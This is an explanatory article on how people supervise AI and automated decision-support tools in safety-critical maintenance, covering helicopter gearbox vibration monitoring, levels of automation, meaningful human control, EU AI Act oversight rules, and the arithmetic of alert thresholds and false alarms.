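# Human supervision of AI decision support in safety-critical maintenance

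## Maintenance decisions and the software that informs them

Decision-support tools for maintenance are programs that analyse equipment data and inform or recommend a person's decision to repair a part, inspect it further, or return the machine to service. Airlines, railways, power stations and process plants use them. Older tools compare a measurement with a limit set by an engineer. Many newer ones are machine-learning models trained on sensor records, inspection images or text. The person supervising a tool has to judge its output, notice what it has left out, and take responsibility for the decision.

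Maintenance is safety-critical where a bad repair or an overlooked fault can kill people. Aviation has unusually explicit definitions of what is critical. A task on an aircraft is critical if an error in doing it could directly endanger the flight. *AMC2 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), lists candidates for review, which cover work on flight controls and autopilots, the fitting of engines and rotors, and the overhaul of gearboxes. The CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), a guide for helicopter operators, also calls a component critical if its failure alone would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

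### Four ways to time the work

Repair after failure means running a part until it breaks, which is sensible for a cabin reading light but unacceptable for a rotor bearing. Under scheduled maintenance, staff inspect or replace a part at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. Under condition-based maintenance, a measurement triggers the work. For example, mechanics change a brake when its remaining thickness reaches a minimum. Predictive maintenance schedules the work using an estimate of when, or how likely, the part is to fail. An airline using it would change the brake at the last convenient overnight stop before it expects the wear to reach that minimum. Condition-based and predictive maintenance often depend on condition monitoring, the measurement of vibration, temperature, oil or sound while the equipment is in use. One aircraft will usually have parts under each of the four regimes.

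The pressure to move away from fixed maintenance schedules is mostly about cost. Meissner (2025), in *Regulatory Pathways To Certifiable CBM Solutions In Aviation*, credits regular inspections with aviation's very high level of safety, but adds that the vast majority of them reveal no defect. Regulators have begun to accept substitutes for these inspections. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) provides guidance for airlines that want to use sensor data in deciding whether an aircraft is airworthy. According to Boeing's *Predictive Maintenance Newsletter*, the first tasks approved for condition-based scheduling on the 787 were tyre pressure, brake wear and fuel filter checks.

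Other faults leave much less time than these slow, visible kinds of wear. The CAA warns that some fatigue failures may be detectable only a few hours before the part breaks, and that faster-turning components tend to fail sooner, so a monitoring system may have to take readings of them more often.

### One bearing, from sensor to release

Most large British passenger helicopters in the North Sea have carried vibration monitoring since the early 1990s. If a small pit forms on the fixed outer ring of a bearing in the gearbox, every roller that passes over the pit causes a slight knock. For n rollers of diameter d, set on a circle of diameter D around a shaft that turns f times a second, there are roughly (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D) knocks per second. With twelve rollers, a d/D of one fifth and 50 turns a second, that is about 240 knocks per second.

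A sensor on the gearbox casing picks up the knocks along with a great deal of gear noise. Software filters the signal to a narrow band of frequencies, traces the outline of what remains, and measures how much energy recurs at the rate a damaged bearing would produce. The result is a single health score, which the CAA calls an indicator. Most of the decisions at this stage were made long before the flight, when the design organisation, the company that holds the approval for the monitoring system, chose the indicators and recommended a threshold for each. The pilot makes no decisions at this stage. Recording should start automatically, and the CAA considers the systems too unreliable to show alerts in the cockpit.

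After landing, maintenance staff download the data to a ground station, and the software raises an alert if the indicator is above its threshold. For a bearing deep inside a gearbox, an alert is a reason to investigate but does not by itself ground the aircraft. The CAA expects alerts that forbid further flight only for rotors and external shafts, where the manufacturer has published vibration limits. GPMS, a maker of helicopter monitoring systems, says that where no physical limit exists, the threshold marks a statistical departure from normal, and that deciding what to do about a finding is "effectively a risk-management strategy rather than one of regulatory compliance".

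So a technician has to judge whether something is wrong with the bearing. The ground station should show the indicator's recent history and, ideally, the same reading from other aircraft in the fleet. The maintenance manual sets out diagnostic steps, which may begin with the sensor. The technician may conclude that nothing is wrong, ask the design organisation for help, or put the bearing under close monitoring, which typically means a download at least every ten hours. The CAA does not accept close monitoring as a long-term solution.

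A technician who finds a bearing that looks bad usually does not decide whether to replace it. Under the CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, a maintenance organisation that discovers a new defect must ask the person or organisation responsible for the aircraft's continuing airworthiness to agree to the repair. If they decline, the maintenance organisation may release the aircraft only within the aircraft's approved limitations, and must enter the unfinished work on the release certificate.

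Release to service is the formal decision, by an authorised person, that equipment may be used again. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2023) divides the work leading to this decision among several roles. A mechanic who changes a bearing signs off that task. In a large overhaul, licensed support staff verify the work as it proceeds. Certifying staff then satisfy themselves that the whole job has been done properly and issue the release certificate. They may check an experienced crew on a familiar task more lightly, but EASA does not allow them to skip verification, rely on paperwork alone, or verify the work remotely.

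Even a careful final check of completed work may not reveal a fault that was left out of the work order, so it cannot be relied on to catch earlier software errors. The CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* explains that the certificate covers the work in the work order. The signatory must also know of no unresolved problem that endangers the flight. If the technician dismissed the alert, or the threshold was too high to trigger one, the work order contains no bearing job and the certifier can sign in good faith.

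### What the tools take in and give out

The bearing monitor detects a fault that has already begun. Failure-prediction tools use similar sensor readings, often with repair records, to output a named component and the probability or time of its failure. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe the case of a Boeing 737 MAX valve that regulates the temperature of air taken from the engine. The supplier traced most failures to a tearing seal. Boeing engineers then wrote logic to detect the start of a tear from recorded flight data, before it could trigger a maintenance light and delay a departure. Transmitting and processing the recordings took one to two days, so they built a second version that uses data processed on board and alerts in real time.

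Tools that read inspection data use images or signals that someone has collected deliberately. Much of this data comes from non-destructive testing, the search for flaws without damaging the part, for example with ultrasound or eddy currents. Software can also mark suspected defects in video from a borescope, a thin camera that inspectors feed into an engine. *Jet Engine Borescope Inspections Boosted with AI Assist* (Cook, 2024) describes one such model from GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies for the high-pressure compressor. The companies report that recall (the share of real defects that the model marks) rose by 33.6% over their previous version, and precision (the share of its marks that are real defects) by 13.5%. The article does not give the previous version's recall or precision, so an inspector cannot work out from these increases how many defects the model still misses.

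Tools that recommend actions base them on the state of a plant or fleet. In a power station, such a tool might advise reducing the load on a pump until the next shutdown. In trucking, according to PYMNTS's *AI Targets Trucking’s $15 Billion Breakdown Problem*, software now turns the more than 25,000 readings that a heavy vehicle produces daily into a proposed repair and a service window that fits the truck's route. Prediction and recommendation are closely linked in such products, but the difference changes the supervisor's task because a proposed action can be wrong even when the diagnosis behind it is right.

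Language-model assistants take a question in ordinary words, sometimes with manuals or maintenance records attached, and reply in text. A mechanic might ask for the torque on a fitting or for earlier cases of the same fault. Cook also reports that GE Aerospace gave its 52,000 employees a general assistant of this kind, built with Microsoft, in October 2024. It was not specifically a maintenance tool.

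### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed rule is a calculation that engineers wrote down, such as "raise an alert if the indicator exceeds 5". A learned model gets its calculation from examples, and nobody chose the numbers inside it. Many systems fall in between. The CAA allows a threshold to be an absolute vibration level, a level that reflects fleet experience, or one that the system learns for an individual helicopter. In the last case, the number comes from data, but the comparison is still a simple rule that a technician can retrace.

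Boeing uses both approaches. Its engineers developed the 737 MAX valve alerts from a physics-based model of how the system should behave. Such models also have limits, since one built for steady cruise may not capture what happens when conditions change quickly. On older aircraft, whose designers retired long ago, Boeing applies machine learning to the air-conditioning, pneumatic and flight-control systems, partly to rediscover behaviour that the original engineers understood.

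Both fixed rules and learned models can become outdated. Sindewald and his co-authors expect learned models to drift, meaning that their accuracy changes as the equipment and its use come to differ from the training data, and they advise teams to set limits on drift early and monitor it. The valve alerts became outdated because the supplier redesigned the part to prevent the tear, and Boeing has been suppressing the old alerts for airlines that report having fitted the new version. When an alert looks odd, a technician can usually trace a fixed rule back to the measurement that triggered it, whereas a learned model may provide little to check beyond a score. Evidence about how well people supervise one kind of software therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

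### Basic terms

The same few words describe how tools and people go wrong in all of these settings.

- Threshold: the score or measurement above which the tool raises an alert. With a threshold of 5, a bearing that scores 4.9 produces no message.
- False alarm: an alert about a component that is sound. A loose sensor rattles, the score jumps, and mechanics open a healthy gearbox. (The CAA uses "false alarm" only where unnecessary maintenance followed, and "false alert" where an investigation ended the matter.)
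- Miss: a real fault that the tool, the person or both fail to report. The AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2026), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, concerns a helicopter whose monitoring system recorded excessive bearing readings the day before an accident in 2016, without maintenance staff identifying them.
- Base rate: the share of monitored components that are really faulty at a given time. Two bad bearings among 1,000 make a base rate of 0.2%.
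- Reliance: how far a person's decision follows the tool, whether or not the tool is right. An inspector who accepts 98 of 100 outputs relies on it heavily, which is fine if those 98 were correct.
- Automation bias: accepting a tool's output, or its silence, without the checks that would reveal its error. An inspector skips the stretches of video that the software left unmarked, and one of them shows a crack.
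- Override: a decision that goes against the tool's output. An engineer stops a pump with a healthy score because it smells of hot oil.
- Meaningful control: supervision by a person with the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. A qualified engineer who has the vibration history, an hour to study it and the power to hold the aircraft has meaningful control. The same engineer with a green light and two minutes does not.
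- Seeded fault: a known fault or flaw signal that somebody places in the work to test whether it is found. A trainer might add a recorded crack signal to a batch of ultrasound scans.

### What is in use

By 2025 Boeing was managing a catalogue of thousands of alerts across its aircraft types, according to Sindewald and colleagues. Smaller airlines are also adopting maintenance software. TransNusa became the first Indonesian airline to adopt Airbus's Skywise Core X2 and Fleet Performance+ for predictive maintenance, as Comoglio reported on 1 October in *TransNusa Adopts Airbus Skywise Core X2 and Fleet Performance+* (2026). Aer Lingus is putting an AI planning platform into its operations, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*. Boeing introduced Dataliner, a maintenance platform built with Microsoft, on 20 October, according to Comoglio's *Boeing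 Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft* (2026), but the launch alone does not show that airlines are using it.

Performance figures come mainly from the companies that sell or run the tools. A GE Aerospace representative in India credits AI forecasting with cutting the turnaround for engine work by around five days (The Pioneer, *GE Aerospace taps AI to cut engine maintenance turnaround time*, August 2026). Systems at Volvo and Mack Trucks reportedly cut the time to diagnose a breakdown by 70%. Both figures measure speed and don't show how many faults the tools missed or how often staff corrected them.

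With these systems, mechanics, truck-monitoring specialists and engine inspectors spend less time looking for signs of a fault and more time judging what software has found. Airlines traditionally sent mechanics to check a 787's tyres at set times, but with condition-based scheduling the mechanic goes when data show a check is needed. Specialists at Volvo's monitoring centre review AI-generated alerts from nearly 85,000 connected trucks and arrange service visits. An engine inspector using the borescope software sees video with suspect places already marked. These workers may find a fault that the software misses only if they still look for faults themselves.

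## Deciding what the tool may do and what a person must decide

How much of the job an employer hands to software partly determines whether mechanics still look for faults themselves. An airline or plant operator decides how much to hand over when it introduces a tool, and it can decide differently for each component. It may let software book the replacement of a reading light but require an engineer's judgement on an engine bearing.

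### From information to automatic action

Suppose a pump in a power station starts to vibrate more. A tool that only informs would plot the readings and leave an engineer to work out the cause and remedy. A tool that recommends would propose changing a bearing. It could also draft the work order and wait for approval, or book the job for Thursday unless the engineer vetoes it by Wednesday. A fully autonomous tool would stop the pump by itself and report afterwards.

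The usual reference for such choices is *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It describes ten levels of automation for decisions. The computer offers no help at level 1, a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. It carries out the suggestion at level 5 if a person approves, and at level 6 unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for a person. It always reports the action at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports at level 9 only if the computer determines that it should. At level 10 it decides and acts without any human input.

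In a busy maintenance office, the step from level 5 (approval) to level 6 (veto) matters a great deal because it changes what happens when nobody reads the message. A job that needs approval doesn't happen, so the pump keeps running with its worn bearing, while a job that is only subject to veto goes ahead. A veto is therefore suitable when the tool proposes an extra inspection, but a proposal to postpone an inspection should require approval.

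### Gathering, analysing, deciding and acting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied levels of automation separately to four stages of work: gathering data, analysing them, choosing what to do, and doing it. They did not intend one number to describe a whole system. The helicopter bearing monitor is highly automated in the first two stages, and people carry out the other two.

Looking at each stage separately can show that a tool labelled "information only" has been delegated decisions. If the ground station lists only the bearings above their thresholds, nobody considers the others, and the software has in effect decided that they need no work. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025), in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, treat even the choice of a failure-prediction tool as part of delegation, because maintainers who rely on its recommendations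 hand over the analysis and the ranking of jobs. The users they studied cared most about performance, then effort, then transparency. An operator that chooses a tool by those priorities may get one that is accurate but whose occasional errors are hard for a technician to recognise.

The scheme describes who does what better than it predicts how well they will do it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often do not match real-life observations. A maintenance organization can use the four stages as a checklist, but it still has to watch what its own technicians do with the tool.

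### Criteria for handing over a decision

Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed judging a level of automation first by its effect on people (their workload, awareness, complacency and skill), and then by the tool's reliability and how much harm a wrong outcome would cause. For a particular maintenance decision, the main considerations are how serious a missed fault would be, whether someone can reverse the action, how much time there is, and whether the person has evidence that the tool lacks.

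A shortage of time can be a reason to automate more. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people can need ten minutes to notice, understand and correctly handle a crisis. If a turbine could destroy itself in seconds, an engineer's approval would come too late, so power stations fit automatic trips that shut the turbine down. The trip works because a stopped turbine is safe. A helicopter gearbox has no equivalent, since stopping it in flight would bring the helicopter down.

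The table applies the four criteria to a fan that circulates cabin air and to a bearing in a helicopter's main gearbox. We assume the aircraft can fly safely without the fan, and that a separate device cuts power to the fan if it overheats.

| | Cabin fan | Gearbox bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a miss | A stuffy cabin, perhaps a delay | Possible loss of the helicopter and everyone aboard |
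| Reversibility | A needless replacement costs a spare and some labour | A needless inspection costs time; nobody can undo a flight on a failing bearing |
| Time available | Usually days, and a late repair is tolerable | Uncertain, and for some fatigue failures only hours |
| Evidence the person can add | Little, perhaps a crew report of noise | Metal particles in the oil, a sensor check, recent repairs |
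| Suitable arrangement | Software books the replacement unless a planner vetoes it | Software may call for an inspection; a qualified person decides whether to clear the alert |

For the fan, the airline can automate data gathering, analysis and most of the decision. The planner's veto is useful when the tool lacks a relevant fact, such as that the aircraft leaves the fleet next week. A mechanic still fits the new fan, and an authorised person still releases the aircraft to service. If a failed fan could fill the cabin with smoke, missing a fault would be more serious, and the division of work between the tool and people would change.

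Clearing a helicopter with a failing gearbox is so much worse than grounding a sound one that it makes sense to treat the two decisions differently. An operator could let the software ground the helicopter automatically but allow only a qualified person to lift the hold. That would be stricter than the CAA's guidance on internal bearings. Some sound helicopters would miss flights, and staff who see too many needless holds may start lifting them as a matter of routine. Automatic clearance has no comparable safeguard. If a loose sensor lowers the score and the software closes the alert, the bearing may break before anyone looks at it again.

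### What meaningful control requires

Leaving the gearbox decision to a technician achieves little if the technician cannot make it well. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as an activity in which an organisation deliberately assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They give three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening, which fit a gearbox alert closely.

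- Available information: the technician needs the bearing's vibration history, and needs it before the next flight.
- Detection: the rising trend must be noticeable. A small icon on the fourth screen of a crowded display could defeat an otherwise capable technician.
- Interpretation: the technician must know what a reading means, including that a sudden drop may come from damaged wiring.
- Capability to act: this covers skill, authority and willingness, and also coordination with others who share the job.
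- Feasibility: holding the helicopter must be a realistic option. If there is no spare aircraft and every cancellation brings a call from the customer, a technician with full formal authority may seldom use it.

Gaube and colleagues warn that when such conditions are missing, oversight can create an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A manager may then blame the technician for a failure that the display or the staffing made likely.

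The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and relies mostly on a synthesis of earlier work. The team tried its planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on maintenance, and did not measure whether using it reduced harm. In the hiring case, though, the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the checking to the other. A maintenance technician and a certifier could do the same with an alert, especially when the certificate covers only the work in the work order.

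Technicians cannot provide all of the oversight themselves. Someone who reviews one alert at a time will not see that a threshold is too high across the fleet, because the faults it misses trigger no alerts. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a systemic layer, in which developers or specialists examine performance over many cases and can retrain or redesign the tool, and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. For the bearing monitor, the systemic layer would include the design organisation that chose the thresholds. The technician needs a way to contact that organisation, and someone there must respond.

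Safety science puts more weight on what happens before the alert. Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents", within the limits of human ability. They draw on literature, accident cases and expert workshops. They also use a standard ranking of safety measures, which puts removing a hazard first and procedures and training near the bottom. By that ranking, the redesigned seal in Boeing's air-conditioning valve is a better measure than reading valve alerts more carefully, because it prevents the tear.

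Where the hazard remains, they recommend analysing the safety-critical task before designing the display, then testing the display with its users. Once the tool is running, supervisors also have to manage overload and boredom. After an accident, investigators should ask what the person could see and why the action made sense at the time, and treat "human error" as the start of the inquiry. These recommendations rest largely on experience with conventional automation in aviation, shipping and the oil industry. They should also apply to learned models, though a learned model's scores are harder to trace.

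### When human intervention makes a reliable tool worse

All of this assumes that a person's involvement helps. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, question letting people make the final decision for ethical or legal reasons when the software is more reliable. In the road-image experiment they discuss, people checking an AI system's marks had error rates of about 18% to 22%, compared with about 11% for the system alone, although the two figures come from different measures. Rieger and Manzey (2020), who studied luggage screening, also note that people with a decision aid often perform worse than the aid alone.

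A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

so review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of the tool's errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, review lowers the error rate slightly, to about 1.8%. If the tool is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 1.2%, more than double. The better the tool, the fewer errors there are to correct and the more correct outputs there are to spoil.

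This is a serious objection to approving every output by hand, but it counts all errors equally, and clearing a cracked bearing is more dangerous than ordering an unnecessary gearbox inspection. An operator can keep most of the benefit of human judgement by letting anyone add an inspection on suspicion, but requiring new evidence or a second qualified person before anyone clears an alert.

The result also depends on where the reviewer's evidence comes from. People in the road-image experiment looked at the same pictures as the software and had at most ten seconds. A technician can take an oil sample or swap the sensor, and so has a real chance of finding an error that the software could not have found. If the reviewer has only the tool's score, the objection is much stronger, and requiring an approval signature probably delays the work more than it improves safety. An employer would do better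 to have that person independently inspect a sample of parts.

The 0.5% in the example is an average over past cases, and it may be a poor guide to a new gearbox design or a fault too rare to appear in the test data. An operator needs evidence from its own equipment before it overrules its engineers on the basis of a vendor's average.

Söffker and Shyshova also point out that people shape an automatic decision when they design the software, choose its training data and tune it, so a final signature is not the only form of human control. But someone who designed the software two years ago cannot know that this gearbox had a hard landing yesterday.

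### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with tools that inform or recommend. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, and its only rule on confirmation by two people concerns remote biometric identification.

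Compliance will be hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, a vendor could warn about over-reliance in its training course while the airline gives its technicians two minutes per alert.

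Many maintenance tools will fall outside Article 14. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a tool that only checks vibration against a fixed limit would not normally count as AI. The European Commission describes two routes by which AI systems can be classed as high-risk.

One route to high-risk classification covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the detection of worn parts "whose failure may lead to harm to people or property" as a safety function. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. A learned model that detects wear in a pressure vessel could meet both conditions, even as a remote service. The gearbox monitor also has a safety function,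 but a tool that monitors the cabin fan for comfort would not qualify unless its failure could endanger someone.

Aircraft and trains, however, fall under Annex I, Section B, a separate part of the Act's product list. The European Commission says that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to high-risk systems in that section, which excludes Article 14. The content of Article 14 is meant to reach aviation through later aviation rules, which the Commission must write with the Act's high-risk requirements in mind.

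The other route covers critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the tool must be a safety component used to manage or operate that infrastructure, and that its user must be an officially designated critical entity. A tool that detects a need for maintenance can qualify if neglecting that maintenance would directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity.

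Yet the draft's examples mostly place predictive maintenance outside the high-risk class. The European Commission excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because it does not directly control safety functions and other safety systems keep working independently. It also excludes predictive maintenance of road infrastructure, which it treats as one precaution among several. The line is less clear for electricity. A tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but one that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not. A power company might reasonably struggle to classify its own software, and the final guidelines may draw the line differently.

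An advisory role can help keep a tool out of the high-risk class, but advisory tools are the ones whose users are prone to automation bias. A tool's legal classification is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision it needs.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure route and 2 August 2028 for the product route. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. McCann FitzGerald says infrastructure systems already in use before the 2027 date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

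### Aviation and nuclear guidance

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) classifies AI systems into three levels. Level 1 is assistance, divided into 1A, which supports a person's perception and analysis, and 1B, which supports the choice of action. Level 2 is teaming, in which the system makes some decisions and carries them out under a person's direction or supervision. At level 3 the system decides and acts with little or no supervision. A learned bearing monitor that only produces a score would probably be 1A, and one that proposed a repair would be 1B. Software that books a fan replacement unless someone objects looks more like level 2.

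The concept paper is guidance and does not bind operators. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering levels 1 and 2. The existing rules on who may release an aircraft apply whatever the software's level.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators advise developers to manage an AI system according to how autonomous it is and what would happen if it failed. They also advise developers to consider human and organisational factors and the system's performance throughout its life. These principles create no new legal duties, and plants remain subject to their ordinary safety requirements. Under the principles, a tool that suggests when to inspect a pump in the car-park drainage would need only light justification, but one that could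 postpone work on a reactor's emergency cooling pump would need far stronger justification, even if an engineer had to approve each postponement.

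## Setting alert thresholds that staff can keep up with

An engineer with the authority to stop a pump may overlook its failing bearing if 200 other alerts arrive in the same week. The number of alerts depends largely on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms, so staff get fewer alerts and a larger share of them are correct, but the system also misses more real faults.

Setting a threshold means trading missed faults against false alarms because the scores of sound and faulty components overlap. Suppose healthy pump bearings score between 1 and 5 on a vibration indicator, and damaged ones between 4 and 9. A threshold of 4.5 will pass some damaged bearings and flag some healthy ones, and moving it a little will reduce one kind of error but increase the other. To reduce both, the operator needs better evidence, such as data from a second sensor or a longer recording. This applies to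 learned models as much as to fixed limits.

One compromise is to wait for a second high reading before raising an alert. Staff then do not have to investigate when a loose connection produces a single false high reading, but a real fault has more time to grow, which is dangerous if the part can fail within hours.

### How many alerts are right

Consider software that monitors 10,000 components a week, of which 10 are faulty. The base rate is 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of faulty components that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound components that do. With a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are right is

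bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The top line is the share of all components that are faulty and trigger an alert. The bottom line adds the share that are sound but still trigger one. The table compares two settings of the same tool, assuming a technician needs 20 minutes to check each alert.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Correct alerts per week | 9 | 7 |
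| False alarms per week | about 200 | about 20 |
| All alerts per week | about 209 | about 27 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 4% | 26% |
| Checking time per week | 70 hours | 9 hours |
| Faults missed per week | 1 | 3 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, false alarms far outnumber the nine correct alerts, because there are 999 sound components for every faulty one. A vendor's test can be badly misleading if faults are much more common in the test than in the fleet. If the vendor tested the low threshold on a collection in which half the components were faulty, 98% of the alerts would be right. In the fleet, only 4% of the alerts from the same tool at the same setting would be right. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and combine them with the base rate in its own equipment.

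The detection rate is the harder of the two to measure because faults are rare. A tool that caught 9 of the 10 faults in a trial could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 56% to almost 100%.

Lowering the threshold adds 182 alerts a week, only two of which identify real faults. Checking all 182 takes about 61 hours, or about 30 hours for each extra fault found. That time is worth spending to find a cracked bearing in a helicopter gearbox, but probably not to find a fault in a cabin fan.

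These figures assume that the team has the 70 hours a week needed to check every alert. If it has only 40, it can check 120 of the 209 alerts. Working through them in order of arrival, it would find about five faults a week, fewer than the seven it would find with the high threshold, and the backlog would grow by 89 alerts a week. In that order, the low threshold finds more faults only if the team has more than about 54 hours. A team with 40 hours that checks the highest scores first would find all seven of the faults above the high threshold, and roughly one more in its remaining time.

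Actual workloads vary more than this. A software update or a cold morning can set off dozens of false alarms at once, and some checks take a whole shift. Doubling the false alarms for one week at the low threshold would add about 67 hours of work.

### When acting pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a component fails before the next chance to repair it, R the cost of repairing it now, and F the cost of letting it fail. Repair costs R for certain, while waiting costs pF on average. So it pays to repair when

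p > R / F

If a replacement costs $3,000 and a failure in service costs $60,000, the airline should replace the part when the probability of failure exceeds 5%. Assume that every faulty component in the earlier example would fail if left alone. At the high threshold, a flagged part has a 26% chance of failing, so replacing it without further checks makes sense. At the low threshold, the chance is about 4%, and replacing all 209 flagged parts would cost $627,000 to prevent failures costing $540,000.

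A cheap inspection changes which threshold is better. If an inspection costs C and reliably shows whether the part is faulty, the airline pays C for every inspection but R only for the parts that need it. Inspecting then beats waiting when p is greater than C / (F − R), which is about 0.18% for a $100 inspection. About 1% of the extra alerts at the low threshold are right, well above that level. With inspections, the low threshold saves about $492,000 a week and the high one about $396,000, provided the staff can keep up. The right threshold depends on what people do with an alert, so an airline that sets it before writing the maintenance procedure may get it wrong.

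A failure usually costs much more than the part itself, as when a $500 valve strands an aircraft overnight. In a presentation on predictive maintenance, Boeing (2019) says better alerts can reduce the costs of flight disruption, component repair, logistics, engineering work and lost productivity among maintenance staff.

The rule depends on several assumptions that often fail. The probability must be accurate, so that about one in twenty parts given a 5% chance of failure do fail. Many tools instead produce a score from 0 to 100 that isn't a probability. The probability must also cover the right period, since a 5% chance of failure by Friday is more urgent than a 5% chance by next summer. The repair must work without introducing a new fault, and its cost should include the useful life left in the discarded part. The simple version of the rule also leaves out a third choice, such as running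 the pump at reduced load.

The rule is much less useful where failure can kill people. Suppose inspecting a gearbox costs $20,000 and someone values the loss of a helicopter and everyone aboard at $500 million. Under the rule, the operator would inspect at any probability of failure above 1 in 25,000. No operator has seen enough gearbox failures to know whether a given score corresponds to a probability of 1 in 25,000 or 1 in 2,500, and a tenfold error in the estimate could reverse the decision. The people at risk are also not the ones who save $20,000 when an inspection is skipped. Operators can reasonably use the rule to add inspections beyond what the regulator and manufacturer require, but not to excuse a known defect or a reading above a published limit.

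An alert that depends on a person's response can also provide only limited safety. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a "low integrity" safety alarm for the process industries, which works only if the operator takes the right action. It credits such an alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10. If an unprotected fault would kill someone once in 100 years, the alarm and the operator together could reduce that to once in 1,000 years at best. A plant that needs once in 10,000 years must add further protection, such as an automatic trip.

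### How airlines develop, test and retire alerts

Boeing's engineers do the cost calculation early. In the process that Sindewald and colleagues describe, a team first checks whether an alert already exists for the problem and whether mechanics have a procedure for responding to it. The team then gathers what the company knows about the failure: what normal operation looks like, how to recognise past failures in the records, and how well an alert must perform to be worth its cost. Data scientists start extensive work only after these steps.

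The team develops the alert on historical data and then beta-tests it on live data with a small group of users. The live test matters because developers who already know when each part failed can easily find a pattern that fits. It also shows whether the people who receive the alert can use it. Before the alert goes to the whole fleet, the team trains users and updates the documents.

Airlines sometimes find signs of wear in their own flight data. Boeing describes a 787 operator that searched its flight recordings and found a signature of wear in a motor-driven compressor, part of the system that conditions cabin air. Boeing and the airline validated the signature together and moved the detection on board the aircraft. Boeing planned to offer the alert to all users of its health-monitoring service.

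New alerts then go through a burn-in period before formal performance reporting begins. The main measure during this period is the alert rate, or the number of alerts per flight. If a fleet makes 20,000 flights a month and the developers expected 10 alerts but got 40, the threshold should be reviewed, even though nobody yet knows which alerts were right. Rare failures need a longer burn-in. Once airlines start acting on the alert, developers use their feedback to adjust it until its use settles down. Sindewald and colleagues recommend measuring how well the alert prevents failures only after that point.

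Boeing has too many alerts to examine each one closely, so the team proposes screening them by how users respond. An alert that airlines usually reject or allow to expire counts as poor, and one that they accept and complete counts as good. Engineers would calculate precision and recall, the measures used for the borescope software, only for the worst performers. The team recognises that this approach can underrate some alerts. An airline may let a good alert expire because the airline has no spare part, and an alert meant to help diagnosis may score poorly on measures designed for prediction.

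A more serious weakness is that user responses provide little information about missed failures. An alert that fires rarely and is always right would score very well even if it missed half the failures, and so would one that mechanics accept out of habit. An airline can check for misses by having engineers look back at each part that broke in service to see whether the alert came in time. This takes more work, but it finds faults that produced no alert for mechanics to respond to.

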